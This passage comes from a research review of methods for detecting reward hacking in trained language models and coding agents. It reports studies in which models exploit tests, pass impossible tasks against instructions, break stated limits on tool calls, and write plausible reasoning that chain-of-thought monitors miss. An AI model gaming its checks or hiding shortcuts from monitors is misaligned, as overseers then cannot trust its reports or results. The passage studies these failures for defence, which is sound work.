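The best case for checking outputs is the renaming check that Helff and colleagues used on their train puzzles, known as isomorphic perturbation testing. In the smallest puzzle, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. Suppose one model answers with a rule, that a train goes east if it has a red car. Another answers with a list, that train0 goes east and train1 goes west. The researchers' method, isomorphic perturbation testing, takes three steps:

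1. Check both answers on the original puzzle. Both give the right labels, so both pass.
2. Rename every train and car but keep the colours. Train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, so t1 now has the red car and goes east.
3. Check the same two answers on the renamed puzzle. The rule finds a red car on t1 and correctly labels it eastbound. The list mentions only train0 and train1, which no longer exist, so t1 gets no label and the list fails.

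An answer that passes the first check but fails the second counts as a shortcut. The tester needs only the model's answer, not its weights or reasoning. A correct rule passes both checks no matter how the model words it.

The method can still miss a shortcut. A model could list a separate description for each eastbound train, such as "a train with a long red car" or "a train with a short green car and a roof". Renaming doesn't change these descriptions, so the list would pass both checks as long as no westbound train matched an entry. Exposing this shortcut would require testing the list on new trains or limiting the length of the rule.

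#### Which models took the shortcut

Helff and colleagues gave 14 models 1,000 puzzles across 20 levels of difficulty. They found no shortcuts in the eight models they class as trained without RLVR. In the other six, they counted 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. One of those six, GPT-5 mini, took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

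GPT-5 mini also solved more puzzles honestly when it reasoned for longer, so the extra shortcuts did not come from more failures. Based on the published accuracy figures, it left about 450 puzzles unsolved at low effort and used a shortcut on none of them. At high effort, it left about 205 unsolved and used a shortcut on about 40% of them.

One small model, GPT-5 nano, took 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts. The pattern by difficulty remains without it, since the other models took 4 shortcuts in the easier half and 128 in the harder half.

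The comparison between models with and without RLVR is weaker evidence. The models also differ in size, design and training data, and the researchers had to presume how developers trained the closed ones. Two Olmo 3 models that did go through RLVR took no shortcuts either. Three of the eight models in the group without RLVR belong to the Ministral 3 family, and Helff and colleagues describe them as reasoning models. According to the developers' report, *Ministral 3* (2026), the reasoning versions went through GRPO on mathematics, code and visual problems, so they may be in the wrong group. The three models also wrote valid logic programs only about half the time, which left them fewer chances to pass any check.

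In a closer comparison, Olmo 3 32B took no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had a longer run of the same RLVR training, took 13. All of these counts come from one benchmark, so they may not carry over to mathematics or ordinary code.

#### One model, two verifiers

A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each. One copy earned its reward on the original puzzles and the other on the renamed ones, with everything else the same.

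In the first run, the scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, leaving a final gap of about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Each verifier was used in only one run, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the contrast fits the faulty-reward explanation well. A stricter check of the output was enough to prevent the shortcut because the shortcut was visible there.

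### Running a program or reading it

An engineer can check a program by running it against tests or by reading it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared these methods on 154 hard programming problems, using coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agents could see and edit most of the tests, but the researchers held back up to ten per problem. A program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one might be a shortcut. A language-model judge also read each finished program, and people reviewed the cases that either method flagged.

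Fourteen programs passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven of them clearly exploited the tests, and three used a rough method that suited the tests but didn't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked a special case. Three more programs used rough methods that happened to pass every test, including the hidden ones. In a few cases, an agent tried to exploit the tests and failed even the visible ones, so checking only successful programs would miss these attempts.

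The judge did better. On the 145 problems with consistent instructions and tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known case, and the hidden tests added little to its verdicts. But the comparison of judges rests on only 12 confirmed cases, and people did not read every program that all the detectors passed. On the other nine problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions, GPT-5 made four errors, most of them debatable.

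This judge read only the problem and the final program, so its success still counts in favor of checking outputs. It could work because a program shows the method it uses, unlike a letter in a multiple-choice test, which reveals nothing about how the model chose it.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) identifies shortcuts without a judge. It alters the tests so that they contradict the written instructions, and tells the agents to follow the instructions. A program that does so then fails, so every pass reveals a shortcut. This is a crossed test, because the tests normally agree with the task but now accept the wrong program.

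In one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks that involved repairing real software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on short, self-contained problems. On another set of short problems, stricter wording in the instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%. The pass rate therefore depends on the instructions and can't serve as a fixed measure of a model's honesty.

Agents took more shortcuts on the impossible versions of easier tasks, the opposite of the pattern in the train puzzles. These results are compatible because the shortcut in a train puzzle becomes more attractive as the honest solution gets harder to find, whereas honest work never passes in an impossible task, and the agent still has to understand the code well enough to make a shortcut work. Zhong and colleagues suggest that harder projects may take more time to understand.

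The method depends on the altered tests being impossible to pass honestly. Zhong and colleagues ran known good solutions on the altered project tasks and discarded any task that a good solution passed, but they had no standard solutions for the short problems. The tasks also can't measure how often a model takes a shortcut when it could succeed honestly. On the 145 consistent problems in *EvilGenie*, no agent clearly exploited the tests in more than 2.1% of its runs.

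#### Monitors that read the whole record

Any pass on an impossible task must come from a shortcut, so these tasks can also test monitors, which are language models that read the record of an agent's work and flag suspicious behaviour. Zhong and colleagues found that monitors caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the software projects. One monitor missed a case in which the agent had given a plausible engineering reason for a change that contradicted its instructions.

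On these tasks, a passing result was more reliable than a monitor with access to everything the agent had done, so reading the process is not necessarily better than checking the output.

### When honest and dishonest work score the same

For *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which an agent reconciles orders with delivery records and sees a score for the share of orders marked complete. In each of three scripted runs on the same six orders, the score was 1.0 although the agent had handled only half of the orders correctly. The agent had made honest mistakes in one run and manipulated what the score counted in the other two. The gap between the score and the real progress was the same in all three runs, so it could not be used to tell which agents had cheated.

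The record of actions did separate the honest agent from the other two. A program replayed each run, undid the suspected manipulation and recalculated the score. The honest agent's score stayed at 1.0, and the others' scores fell to 0.5.

Kezendirane then tested monitors on 60 unscripted runs by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The runs included 14 attempts to manipulate the score and 35 honest failures. The monitors and the rules had the full action record.

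| Monitor | Attempts caught, out of 14 | Honest failures flagged, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the prompt made the smaller monitor either flag too much or miss too much, while the more capable model separated the two groups better. The fixed rules did best, but they covered exactly the two kinds of manipulation their author had built into the task. Even a complete record can't show whether an agent manipulated the score deliberately or was confused.

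### Rewarding the stated reasons

Another way to look beyond the final answer is to reward a policy for giving the right reasons. Usually nobody can check those reasons exactly, and even a panel of stronger models, like the one that checked rubric judges earlier, can only estimate whether they are right. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found a setting where an exact check is possible. They trained models to explain access rules, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision.

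Suppose a rule blocks any payment that is over the limit and lacks approval. For a payment with both faults, these two features are the minimal sufficient reason. Together they settle the decision whatever the other eight features are, and neither would settle it alone. The reward for an explanation combines its precision P, the share of the cited features that belong to the reason, with its recall R, the share of the reason that it cites:

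F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The full reward also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for a wrong decision. An explanation that cites only the two relevant features has P = 1 and R = 1 and earns 1. One that cites all ten features has P = 0.2 and R = 1 and earns 0.33. A verifier would give both explanations full marks if it checked only the decision, or only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision.

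Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the exact reward and with seven kinds of degraded verifier. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two values, they come from two training runs.

| Verifier used in training | Final true score | Features cited, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
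| Checks only whether the features suffice | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Checks only recall | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Treats related features as one | 0.844, 0.806 | 6.2 → 4.2, 4.0 → 5.4 |
| Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

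With the decision-only verifier, nearly every answer soon earned full reward, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. In a separate check before training, this verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

The verifiers that checked only sufficiency or recall failed differently. They did not penalize irrelevant features, so the model padded its explanations. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Checking the model's reasons therefore gives no protection if the check itself has a gap. The language-model judge did no measurable harm, but it was used in only one training run.

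In a second implementation, the sufficiency verifier led to a lower true score than the exact reward in all ten runs, but the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller gap, but none accounted for it.

#### Right reasons that the model may not have used

This approach needs a task whose rules a program can analyse completely, which excludes most advice, writing and research. It can also mislead when the standard changes. On policies adapted from real software, the padding model had the highest overall F₁ of any variant, 0.779 compared with 0.728 for the base model, because citing nearly everything happened to score well there. The padding was visible only in the separate precision figure.

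The exact reward compares the stated reasons with the rule, but does not measure what the model relied on. A model could guess the decision from an artifact and then cite the right features. In the option-A models, for example, the reasoning was decoupled from the answer.

### How soon the answer is ready

If the written reasoning may be misleading, a tester can measure whether the model needed it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the idea that a shortcut usually takes less work than the task. They cut a model's reasoning off at several points, force it to answer each time, and record the average training reward. If r(x) is that average after a share x of the reasoning, the score is the area under the curve:

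A = ∫ r(x) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1

Two invented responses show the difference. Both earn full reward with their complete reasoning. The areas come from joining the points with straight lines.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs its reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Takes a shortcut | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

To test the score, the researchers planted loopholes in mathematics and coding tasks, either in the prompt or in the verifier. They labeled the shortcuts independently. For loopholes in the prompt, they replaced a hint that gave away the answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed, which is another crossed test. For loopholes in the verifier, they rechecked the same response with the loophole closed.

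In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to use hints in mathematics prompts. The effort score identified its shortcuts with an F1 close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. In the corresponding coding experiment, the effort score reached about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1. The monitors performed poorly because the models wrote plausible reasoning for answers they could already give.

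When a hint took several steps of calculation, however, the model had to write the steps out, and the larger monitor could detect the shortcut. Reading the reasoning therefore works best for shortcuts that take many steps, while the effort score works best for easy ones.

#### What the effort score needs, and when it misleads

The tester needs the model's reasoning, a way to interrupt it and force an answer, and the reward used in training. An outsider can't run the test on a service that hides the reasoning.

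The threshold for a suspicious score is the model's average score before training, which assumes that the model takes no shortcuts at that stage. That assumption can fail if training mostly selects errors the model already made, and the threshold will then be too high. False alarms are also possible, because a model may settle on a correct answer early and keep writing, or guess from the options on a multiple-choice question without much reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how much these habits raise the score on questions known to have no loophole.

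They also expect the score to stop working if developers penalise high scores during training, because the model could learn to reveal the shortcut only at the end of its reasoning, but nobody has tested this.

#### When the reasoning becomes less informative

Training can also make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models that learned to exploit faulty rewards in at least 59% of coding tasks and at least 93% of two other kinds of task. Monitors that read the reasoning often failed to detect the exploitation. In some runs the reasoning had shrunk to a short phrase, and a more capable monitor helped only a little.

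The effect may depend on the model. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports an experiment in which a monitor looked for signs that a hint in the prompt had influenced a coding choice. The monitor's detection rate fell from 75% to 25% as an Olmo model trained on exploitable rewards, but stayed between 88% and 94% for a GPT-OSS model. The samples were small, and being influenced by a hint is different from the exploitation in training.

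### Signs that precede the shortcut

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs of exploitation before it became common. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses, and kept a complete set as the intended measure. At intervals, they showed the model the same set of programs and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what could explain the difference. Two language models graded the replies.

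They also built probes, which estimate the same three abilities from the network's internal activity before it replies. The table gives the training step at which each sign first became clear.

| Sign | In internal activity | In replies |
|---|---|---|
| Can judge whether a program is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Can predict whether the tests will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Can identify a gap between the two | 96 | 103 |

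Sustained exploitation, which the researchers defined as exploitation in at least 25% of programs at two consecutive checks, began around step 164. They also combined the three signs into one score, the share of exploiting programs for which the model gave good replies to all three questions. This score passed its threshold about 40 steps before exploitation passed its own. Among checkpoints that exploited the tests in fewer than 5% of programs, those with high scores reached an average exploitation rate of 37% within 20 steps.

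In about a third of the cases where the model could identify a gap when asked, it had not mentioned that gap in the reasoning it wrote while solving problems.

#### A warning that outlasts the behaviour

At step 180, when the model was exploiting the tests in about 40% of its programs, the researchers switched one copy to the complete tests. Exploitation fell to 3%, so someone who checked only the outputs would have found almost nothing wrong, but the combined score stayed at about 0.73. When the researchers restored the incomplete tests 80 steps later, sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

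The same result shows how the score can mislead, because it measures whether a model can recognise a gap in the tests, which a careful programmer also needs to do. During the 80 honest steps, a high score would have been a false alarm about the model's current behaviour, though a good warning of what would happen under a worse reward.

To ask the questions, an engineer needs access to the model at several points in training, and a collection of programs already known to exploit the tests. Probes also require access to the network's internals. Beigi and colleagues built their probes from the model at step 200, when exploitation was already common, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. An engineer watching a first training run could not have had those probes until then. The probes did work on kinds of exploitation that were not used to build them, though all of these came from the same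 three weaknesses.

Removing the activity that the probes measured lowered the exploitation rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy on a separate measure. This suggests the activity contributes to the exploitation. However, removing it also made ordinary failures more frequent, which limits its value as a remedy.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) applies a similar idea while a model is writing. Its detector learns from the internal activations of a model trained to exploit rewards and those of a control model, so it also requires examples of exploitation beforehand.

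### Which shortcuts each check can see

The choice of check depends on where the shortcut leaves a trace and on what the tester can access.

| Check | Access it needs | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the same output more strictly | The output and a better verifier | Faulty outputs that the first verifier accepted | Correct outputs that relied on an artifact |
| Read the output | The output and a capable judge | A faulty method that the output sets out | The method behind a bare letter or number |
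| Set an impossible task | Control over the tests | Willingness to pass against instructions | How often the policy cheats when honest work could pass |
| Examine the actions | A complete record | Manipulation that scores the same as honest failure | Reliance on an artifact that changes no recorded action |
| Check the stated reasons | A rule that a program can analyse | Right decisions with wrong reasons | Right reasons that the model did not use |
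| Measure reasoning effort | Interruptible reasoning and the training reward | Easy shortcuts behind plausible reasoning | Shortcuts that take as much work as the task |
| Look for internal signs | Training checkpoints, and internals for probes | The ability to exploit a reward before it shows | Whether the policy will use that ability |

When the reward is faulty, a stricter check of the output is often enough, and it is the easiest kind of check to repeat across many models. It can't catch the robot that follows the yellow label, and checks of the process may not either. The robot produces no reasoning or explanations to examine, and it takes the same route as a robot that reads the order. A probe might show that the network responds to the label, but that wouldn't prove that the label determines the robot's route.

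## Can a test find shortcuts nobody has listed?

An engineer who doesn't know that the warehouse robot follows yellow labels has no reason to remove them. The neutralised and crossed tests in earlier sections all began with a named artifact, such as the opponent's paddle in *Pong*, an imitation source tag or a correct answer that was always A. Real training settings have more surface features than anyone can list. A program can instead search for changes that make a training gain disappear.

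### Why new tasks do not help

The usual precaution is to keep some tasks out of training and test the policy on them afterwards. This catches a policy that has memorised particular answers. But, as with the pictures of stars and moons, it can't detect a shortcut that relies on a format the new tasks share with the training tasks.

*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure the usual kind of overfitting by subtracting the gain on held-out tasks from the gain on the tasks used for optimisation. A shortcut based on the format raises both gains, so the difference can stay near zero even if the whole improvement depends on the shortcut.

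The main example is OfficeQA, a benchmark of 246 questions about US Treasury bulletins. In the bulletins, 95.2% of the statements that give a table's units come directly before the table. A system that looked for units only there would do well on new questions about the same documents but badly on documents with a different layout.

Whether an adaptation to a benchmark is a shortcut depends on what stays fixed after testing. A system that writes "Answer: C" because the scoring program needs that format is doing what the task requires, but one that prefers C because right answers are often in that position is taking a shortcut. If every future document is certain to give units before the table, looking for them there does no harm.

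### Lost gain as a difference of gains

Zhu and colleagues optimise the software around a language model while leaving the model unchanged. This software, called the harness, consists of instructions, stored notes and rules for searching and using tools. A second model, the Proposer, rewrites the harness to raise a benchmark score, and can write a shortcut into it, much as reinforcement learning can train one into a policy. Because they do not train a policy, their experiments are evidence about how to search for shortcuts, but not about which shortcuts reinforcement learning produces.

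Let R(H) be the average score with harness H in the original format, and R_b(H) the score after a change b to the format. If H₀ is the starting harness, the two gains and their difference are

G = R(H) − R(H₀)

G_b = R_b(H) − R_b(H₀)

Δ_b = G − G_b

Δ_b is the amount of gain lost. The same definition works for reinforcement learning if the trained policy replaces H and the base model replaces H₀. For the robot that gained 70 points with labels and 15 without them, Δ_b is 55 points.

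Subtracting the starting system's score corrects for changes that make the task harder for every system. If a new format lowers both systems' scores by ten points, the gain doesn't change and the lost gain is zero. A negative lost gain means that the improved system's lead grew.

### Propose, challenge, check and confirm

The method is called Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution (CHASE). For OfficeQA, the researchers divided the questions into separate sets, with 49 for the Proposer, 49 for a third model called the Challenger, 24 for each of three rounds of confirmation, and 76 sealed until the end. Each round has four steps:

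1. The Proposer studies scores and records from its own questions and writes three new harnesses. CHASE keeps the best-scoring harness that loses at most five points of its gain under any change confirmed earlier. The previous harness and the starting one also compete.
2. The Challenger examines the chosen harness and proposes eight changes to the format that might destroy its gain.
3. A program runs seven checks on each proposal. For example, the documents must have the same contents once the change is undone, the scorer must give the same verdicts on sample answers, and no rule may refer to a particular question. CHASE tries two of the valid changes on the Challenger's questions and selects the one with the larger lost gain.
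4. CHASE measures the lost gain from that change again on 24 fresh questions. If it is at least 7.5 points, the change enters an archive, and later harnesses have to withstand it.

These checks compare data and code, so they avoid the doubt in paraphrase tests about whether the meaning has changed. The fresh questions are necessary because the larger of two noisy estimates tends to be too high. In the third round, one change lowered the score by 10.2 points on the Challenger's questions but only 4.2 on fresh ones, so it did not enter the archive.

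### What the search found

In the first round on OfficeQA, the new harness scored 8.2 points above the starting harness in the original format but 5.1 points below it under the Challenger's change, a swing of 13.3 points. The loss on fresh questions was 14 points. All three second-round candidates lost more than five points, so CHASE returned to the starting harness and accepted a smaller gain in the third round.

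The Challenger had suggested that the harness relied on finding units and notes in their usual places. But CHASE tested a change that only renamed and rearranged the data fields around each search result, and left the text inside them in the same order. When the researchers also moved the units and notes, the first-round harness's score stayed the same, with a 95% interval of about four points either way. The search had found that the gain depended on the format, but the evidence did not support the Challenger's explanation.

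On the sealed questions, the final harness scored 68.9% and the starting one 68.0%. There was almost no gain left to lose.

#### Planted artifacts

The synthetic benchmark Syn-Ledger gives a clearer test because the researchers planted the artifacts themselves and didn't tell the Challenger what they were. Each task requires figures from two of twelve accounting documents. In the original version, the two useful documents tended to have short filenames, appear early in search results and share three other features. A neutral version removed all five patterns.

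The table shows results on 208 sealed tasks. HarnessEvolve, a rival method, uses held-out tasks to choose among harnesses. The third harness was optimised directly on the neutral version.

| Harness | Original score | Neutral score | Original gain | Neutral gain | Lost gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 81.9% | 15.2% | – | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% | 11.7 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Optimised on neutral version | 83.0% | 32.7% | 1.1 | 17.5 | −16.4 |
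| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% | 5.3 | 23.1 | −17.8 |

HarnessEvolve had the best original score but lost most of its gain on the neutral version, so choosing by held-out tasks did not prevent the loss.

CHASE's negative lost gain exaggerates the difference between its improvements on the original and neutral tasks. The starting harness failed 18% of the original tasks and 85% of the neutral ones, which left far more room for improvement on the neutral version. CHASE cut failures by 29% on the original version and 27% on the neutral one, so its benefit was about the same in both. HarnessEvolve cut failures by 65% and 4%, so its gain was clearly smaller on the neutral version, whether measured in percentage points or as a share of failures.

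#### Twenty-one programming tasks

Zhu and colleagues also used 51 hard tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which require an agent to change the code of a real software project. They kept 21 sealed. The archived change put tags around the problem description and reversed the order of the data fields in each tool result. They ran each harness five times per task in each format, and the table gives the number of successes out of 105.

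| Harness | Original format | Changed format |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | 59 | 60 |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 | 64 |
| CHASE | 71 | 71 |

HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points, while CHASE kept 10.48 of its 11.43 points. HarnessEvolve's loss of 4.76 points amounts to five runs, because it had four fewer successes and the starting harness had one more. That extra success accounts for all of CHASE's 0.95-point loss. With only 21 tasks, the 95% intervals for the difference in score between CHASE and HarnessEvolve include zero. HarnessEvolve's loss would also have been within the five-point tolerance that CHASE applies to its own harnesses.

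The comparison also favours CHASE because the method had selected its final harness to withstand this change. The researchers then tested a change outside the archive by reversing the columns of tables in OfficeQA. CHASE's final harness and the starting one both scored 67.1% on this test, so the gain disappeared, but it had been only 0.9 points.

The confirmation of the archived change is also open to doubt. Under the change, the harness's gain grew by 16 points on the Challenger's ten programming tasks but shrank by 16 points on the ten confirmation tasks. Much of either figure could be due to chance. CHASE also used the same ten confirmation tasks in every round, whereas on OfficeQA it used fresh ones.

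### What the guarantee assumes

Zhu and colleagues proved a limit on how much gain a harness can lose on an ideal benchmark with no shortcuts. Suppose that applying K archived changes one after another would turn the original benchmark into the ideal one. Let Γ be the largest lost gain measured under any benchmark in the archive, which includes the original. Then, with probability at least 1 − α/2,

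ideal lost gain ≤ K(Γ + √(8 ln(4m/α) / n)) + (K − 1)ρ

where m is the number of benchmarks in the archive and n is the number of sealed tasks. The term ρ is the most that two changes together can cost beyond the sum of their separate costs.

If no combination of archived changes produces the ideal benchmark, K is infinite and there is no limit. The guarantee therefore assumes that the search has already found enough changes to remove every shortcut, but an engineer looking for unlisted shortcuts can't know whether the search has done so. Nobody can measure ρ directly, since it covers every possible harness and every valid change. The proof also treats the tasks as independent draws from one population.

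Even if these assumptions hold, the square-root term is large. It is 139 percentage points for the programming experiment, where m = 2, n = 21 and α = 0.05. Reducing it to five points would take about 16,000 sealed tasks.

### Searching before training

CHASE needs an improved system to attack. An engineer can look for faults in a verifier before any training has taken place.

#### Fuzzing the verifier

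Fuzzing means testing software with many unusual inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to verifiers. Ray's program generates wrong outputs of known types, such as a mathematics answer that contradicts itself, a request to the wrong tool, or code that prints the expected result instead of returning it. A lax verifier and a strict one mark every output, and any output that only the lax one accepts points to a missing check. This method doesn't need a model, unlike the audit of leaky programming exercises, which sampled the base model.

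Ray's deliberately faulty verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool requests and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray designed both the faults and the outputs, so these rates don't estimate how often real verifiers fail.

Some repairs reduced false positives more than others. For mathematics, requiring a marked final answer reduced them from 83% to 23%. Checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and matching numbers more strictly removed the rest. For programs, refusing to accept printed text reduced false positives from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests removed the rest.

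Ray also ran 100 mathematics outputs through math-verify, an existing open-source checker. It accepted all 40 correct outputs and 10 of the 60 that Ray counted as wrong. Those 10 included the right number but did not mark it as the final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on what the task requires.

A search using only the faulty verifier's reward found an exploit within four attempts in all 100 mathematics trials and all 100 tool-request trials. In another experiment, a simple program that chose among fixed answer templates earned 97% of the available mathematics reward, although only 15% of its answers were correct. Ray did not train a neural network, so these figures don't predict how often a language model would learn to exploit the same faults.

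Fuzzing can miss faults outside the types of output chosen for it and faults that the strict verifier shares. It also can't reveal that the robot follows the yellow label, because the robot deserved every reward it earned by doing so.

#### Tasks with a certified shortcut

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that each contain a known way to get more reward by breaking the rules. Shen calls any such route a "shortcut", even if it produces real work. Each task must have one reference run in which the agent reaches the goal within the rules, and another in which it breaks a rule and gets more reward than any run within the rules could.

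Since nobody can try every honest run, the second check relies on an upper limit. If V* is the best honest reward, U the limit and V(s) the reward of the rule-breaking run, the check requires

V* ≤ U < V(s)

Suppose an agent is allowed to make up to ten calls to an outside service, each of which completes one job, and can complete at most five more jobs on its own computer. A run that follows the rules can complete at most 15 jobs. If a run makes 14 calls and completes 18 jobs, it has certainly completed more jobs by breaking the rules than it could have by following them.

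Shen produced more than 800 tasks from eight basic designs. A language model turned each one into a realistic work assignment, and a program then replayed the reference runs through the agent's own tools. In a separate trial, language models proposed 24 new workflows, and seven of them passed all the checks.

Shen used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on a mixture of tasks, a quarter of which gave the highest reward for a violation. After 128 updates, the model committed a certified profitable violation in 97.9% of its attempts at new tasks with a limit on outside calls, although the instructions stated the limit each time.

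An ordinary evaluation could miss this if it included only tasks where the agent had permission for extra calls. In another comparison, training on task reward alone raised the share of the work completed on those tasks from 0.83 to 1.00. On tasks without permission, profitable violations rose from 12.5% to 70.8%.

These tasks can't reveal an unlisted shortcut in someone else's training data. They are useful for testing a search method, because a method that misses a certified shortcut has clearly failed.

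### Removing one artifact can strengthen another

If a search finds a shortcut, the engineer can change the reward to discourage it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that such a change can make another bias worse.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using a second model's score as the reward. Such scores often favour long answers, so they subtracted λ for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each of three λ values: 0, 4 and 8.

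| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a test of only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have suggested that the repair had no side effects. Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed at the base model's level, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

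The reason is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt, which reward models already tend to score lower. But shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could reduce accuracy even if the policy has not learned to gain reward by sounding confident. Training with penalties on both length and confidence would help separate these explanations.

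#### Why a fixed test set can miss the change

The filter formula from the third explanation shows how one bias can hold back another. Suppose a reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, each measured on a standard scale and normally distributed in the base model's outputs. Let c be the correlation between length and confidence in those outputs, and q the correlation between length and quality. If confidence and quality are uncorrelated, removing length from the reward changes the best policy's averages by

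change in confidence = −c/β

change in quality = −q/β

where β is again the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with c at −0.5, the reward for length was holding confidence down. Removing it raises average confidence by 0.5/β. If longer answers also tend to be better, quality falls at the same time.

A fixed collection of test answers may have quite different correlations. Lamparth and colleagues built four base models with the same reward, the same repair and identical scores on the fixed collection. The repair raised quality in one model without changing the other bias. In the remaining three, it changed the other bias, reduced quality or did both. No score computed from the fixed collection alone could distinguish these outcomes.

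Their broad definition of substitution counts any change in another bias when quality doesn't improve. In their four-model construction, the other bias weakens whenever it changes. Reversing the sign of c gives the more worrying case, in which the other bias strengthens.

To distinguish the outcomes, an engineer has to train one policy with the original reward and one with the repaired reward, then compare their outputs for quality and other biases. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias, and none reported all of this evidence. Even a complete comparison covers only the biases the engineer chose to measure, so the engineer still needs a list of them. CHASE partly avoids this problem because its Challenger searches for new weaknesses after each accepted revision, while its archive helps prevent old ones from returning.

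### What a failed search shows

When a search finds no shortcuts, that is evidence only against the shortcuts it could have found. Ray gave 80 faulty tool requests to jsonschema, an open-source program that checks structured data. It accepted none of them, but it had also failed to read any of them, so the test doesn't show whether it would accept a readable request with the wrong contents.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that if the Challenger's change fails confirmation, no valid change can destroy much more of the gain than their tolerances and sampling error allow. The proof assumes that the Challenger has found the most damaging valid change on its own questions, but in practice the Challenger proposed eight changes and CHASE tried two.

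An engineer can estimate how good a search is by planting shortcuts and counting how many the search finds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious shortcut, and the search finds 30% of planted ones. If the search then finds nothing in the system, the chance falls only to 41%. If the search could find 90% of planted shortcuts, the chance would fall to 9%. These figures are probably too optimistic, because people can plant only shortcuts they have thought of. Repeating the search also helps less than it seems to, because the same Challenger is likely to overlook the same things each time.

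Even a very good Challenger can't find some shortcuts. CHASE has to leave the wording of the questions unchanged, so it can't test whether a harness relies on a cue in that wording.

A search for lost gains can also miss a shortcut that existed before training. If the base model and the trained policy rely equally on an artifact, removing it may lower both scores by the same amount, in which case the lost gain is zero. On Syn-Ledger, the starting harness's score fell from 81.9% to 15.2% before anyone had optimised it. Some of that drop may have occurred because useful documents were harder to find within the tool-use limit, but the lost gain excludes the entire drop. An engineer should therefore check both systems' scores under each change as well as the lost gain.

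## A test design that tells the explanations apart

When the warehouse robot does worse without its yellow labels, an engineer can't tell from the drop alone whether the reward was faulty, the training cases were ambiguous or the bare shelves were just unfamiliar. A combined design can usually separate these possibilities by comparing four systems on four test sets and scoring every run with both the training reward and the intended measure. This gives two scores for each of the 16 sets of runs, or 32 in all.

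### The four systems

- The base model shows which cues the policy followed before training. For an agent that starts from random weights, random play can take its place.
- A policy trained on the task reward alone, which in the warehouse is one point per correct item delivered, shows what happens without shaping.
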